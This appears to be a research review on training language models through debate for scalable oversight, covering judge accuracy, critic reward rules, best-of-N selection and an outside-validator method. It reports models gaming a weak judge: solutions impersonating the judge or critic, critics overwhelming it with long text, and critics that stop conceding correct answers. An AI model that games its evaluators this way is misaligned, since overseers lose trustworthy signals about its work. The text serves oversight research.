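The first reported success in training debaters used questions guaranteed to have a correct answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a Llama model to debate two-option questions about long stories, assigning each debater the wrong answer half the time. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, which did not happen with the consultancy methods tested. Anthropic's attempt a year earlier had produced no significant gain. But the 2024 result concerns judges' accuracy on questions with one right option. Michael said in his talk that the aim is to train models to be more accurate themselves, which researchers had not yet shown.

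In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model played both proposer and critic. The judge ruled eight times on whether the proposer's final answer was correct. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

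Under this reward, the proposer and critic compete with each other, but the judge evaluates the proposer's solution on its own. If every solution is wrong, the critic can win every time, and the judge does not have to choose a winner among wrong answers.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls, while the judge's reward keeps rising |
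| Debate | 74.7% | Stays roughly level |
| Rewards from the answer key | 77.3% | Stays roughly level |

Debate's gain at the peak is only two points. The table pools three runs without a critic and four with one. The researchers acknowledge that their 99.9% probability that debate is better is overconfident, because they counted related answers to the same question as independent. The difference after the peak matters more, because without an answer key a developer would not know when to stop training, and a model trained against the judge alone would get worse while its scores improved. The model trained this way learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and these appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete.

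In early runs, the critic also learned to write long critiques that overwhelmed the judge. The post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that accuracy collapsed until the researchers capped the critic's visible text at 50 to 150 words. They acknowledge that a cap may also stop the critic from explaining subtle errors. They tolerate a critic that lies, since they keep only the proposer's first answer.

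Most of the DeepMind critics started with instructions to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. They often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because the critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects the solution. This affects how to read the proposer-critic experiments with untrained models, because the gains in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* came from critics whose agreement gave the judge useful information, and this kind of reward would train them to stop giving it. The DeepMind team also tried allowing draws, the closest thing in these runs to a verdict of "neither". In preliminary runs this did no better than training against the judge alone, or did worse.

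Rebuttals did not improve verdicts in the experiments without training, but they did help in training when the judge was weak. The researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. Its verdicts and the proposer's answers then stayed most accurate when the proposer could reply to the critic. With the ordinary judge, the rebuttal made no difference.

### How far this carries over to rare right answers

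The DeepMind model began training at just under 66% accuracy, so it had plenty of right answers to learn from. One experiment started much lower because the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, and training still brought it up to a similar peak. But this model could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to ignore the instruction, whereas a model that is right 5% of the time because the questions are too hard has to learn how to solve them.

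The team also ran a small test of relative rewards. The judge saw two solutions to the same problem, without a debate, and gave 1 to the one it preferred and 0 to the other. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than the judge that ruled on one solution at a time. If two solutions are each right 65% of the time, independently of each other, both are right in 42% of pairs and both are wrong in 12%. Something other than correctness would then have to decide the winner in more than half of the pairs. At 5% accuracy, that share is over 90%, so the problem would probably be worse.

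The test was preliminary, used the full dataset without holding out any problems, and had no debaters to point out errors. It is evidence against relative rewards from a judge alone, but only indirect evidence against Shah's procedure.

### Choosing among 50 answers

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the best-of-N method mentioned earlier as a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each question, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 model calls per question. A weaker judge scored the results. The researchers then simulated a proposer that picks the solution the judge scored highest out of 10 or 20, and checked how often that solution was right.

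Without a critic, stronger selection lowered accuracy on programming problems even as the judge became more convinced, but it raised accuracy by about 20 points on ARC-AGI-1's grid puzzles. Adding a critic reduced the damage on programming problems and on formal proofs, where it lowered the judge's approval and raised accuracy. A rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs.

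Choosing the strongest critique instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference to accuracy. This may be because the study covers only 28 questions, too few to detect small effects, and also because the harshest critique is not always the truest. A follow-up in the comments suggests that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helps much more than searching for the most damaging one. On one programming problem, a stronger critic helped by finding an input on which the program failed. On another, even the strongest critic could not find such an input, and selecting harder for a convincing critique made things worse.

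How the researchers picked questions limits what the study can show about the both-wrong case. They kept questions that Sonnet 4.6 got right in one to four of eight attempts. Even if the model is right just one time in eight, all 50 of its solutions will be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. A second set contained questions the model got right at least once in 50 attempts. The judge therefore nearly always had a right answer in the pool, a looser version of the guarantee in two-answer experiments. If all 50 solutions are wrong, accuracy is zero whichever one the judge picks, so only a measure of how wrong the solutions are could show whether the critic helped.

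### Penalising agreement on a wrong answer

When a critic is free to agree, it can agree with a proposer that is wrong, and neither side loses anything. In their reply to Michael's objections, Elasky and colleagues described a rule to fix this. They call it mixed-sum, because the two sides' rewards don't always cancel out.

| What happens | Proposer | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| The critic objects and the judge sides with the proposer | Gains | Loses |
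| The critic objects and the judge sides with the critic | Loses | Gains |
| The critic agrees and the answer is right | Nothing | Nothing |
| The critic agrees and the answer is wrong | Loses | Loses |

The bottom row gives both sides a reason to look for errors they would otherwise share. It also removes the reward for objecting to everything, since a critic that objects to a right answer should lose. This would address the main fault of the DeepMind critics. Elasky and colleagues have not yet reported training with the rule.

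Someone has to know that the answer in the bottom row is wrong. An answer key would show this, but a developer who had one could reward the proposer directly, without a debate. The judge could decide instead, but it has no objection to consider and is weaker than the two models that agree on the answer.

In the Opus pair, the critic agreed with 94 answers, 70 right and 24 wrong. When the judge saw only the answer, it rejected 35% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If it rejected the agreed answers at those rates, it would penalise about 24 right answers and 14 wrong ones, so training would discourage correct agreement more often than mistaken agreement. After a full debate, the same judge rejected almost exactly as many answers as the critic objected to, so it would hardly ever apply the penalty.

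Random checks by experts would be a better source. If experts check one in twenty agreed answers and the penalty is twenty times as large, the average penalty is the same as if they checked every agreed answer. The training signal becomes much noisier, though. The checks must be unpredictable. If experts can only check easy questions, the models may learn to be careful on those and agree freely on the rest.

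### Letting an outside check decide

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has an outside validator make the decision instead of the judge. A critic names one thing that is probably wrong with an answer, such as a date in a biography or an input that will crash a program, and the validator checks only that point. If the critic is right, it gets 1 and the writer of the answer gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. Answers that pass become the preferred halves of DPO pairs, and answers that fail become the rejected halves.

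In the main test, the models wrote short biographies, and the validator compared the critic's chosen claim with Wikipedia. The table gives the average results for Qwen3-8B writing eight-sentence biographies of 50 people not used in training.

| Method | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share correct | Outside checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | None |
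| Learned reward model, no outside checks | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | None |
| Check every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC does only slightly better than checking every claim and produces slightly fewer correct claims, so its main advantage is that it needs 5.7 times fewer checks. The comparison with the reward model suggests that outside checks matter more than how the claims to check are chosen.

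This is also the best example here of training without right answers. The average biography contained 12 false claims at the start, so hardly any can have been fully correct, and the average was still three after training. The method worked anyway because a single check gives a kind of partial credit. If the critic picked claims at random, a biography with 12 false claims out of 34 would pass 65% of the time, and one with 3 out of 27 would pass 89% of the time. The more accurate biography gets a higher reward on average, although each check has only two outcomes.

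A perfect critic would remove this partial credit. It would find a false claim in every biography that had one, so two flawed biographies would both fail and the model could not learn which was better. Wu and colleagues define their goal as an answer that passes every possible check, which amounts to an absolute reward for full correctness. As long as no answer is fully correct, training depends on the critic sometimes missing errors. To use a strong critic on hard questions, an experimenter could count how many of its objections hold up instead of stopping at the first.

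The validator is the main limit on applying this method to oversight. Wikipedia can settle a date of birth, and running a program can reveal a crash, but neither can show whether a research plan will work. The method does reduce how much has to be checked, since an expert may be able to check one disputed claim in a report that they couldn't judge as a whole. But it leaves out claims that nobody can check, and a generator could learn to fill its reports with them.

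### A training experiment for the both-wrong case

None of these studies used debate to train a model on questions where the model almost never had a right answer. Experimenters could do so with tasks that let them measure how wrong an answer is, such as solving shortest-path problems or writing biographies.

1. Sample 50 answers to each question and keep the questions with no right answer.
2. Train copies of one model on these questions with four kinds of reward: the judge's preference between two answers, the same preference after a debate, the judge's verdict on one answer, and that verdict after a critic's objections.
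3. Train a fifth copy on the true measure of error, to show how much improvement is possible.
4. On new questions, record the accuracy of each copy, how wrong its wrong answers are, and how often the judge approves of them.

If answers become less wrong after training on debated preferences but not after training on the judge's preference alone, that would support Shah's argument. If approval rises while the error stays the same, the model is learning to persuade from the debaters. Before training, the experimenter should also check the preferences by measuring how often the judge picks the less wrong answer with and without a debate. This takes far less work than a training run, and if the rate stays near 50% even with a debate, there is little reason to train on those preferences.
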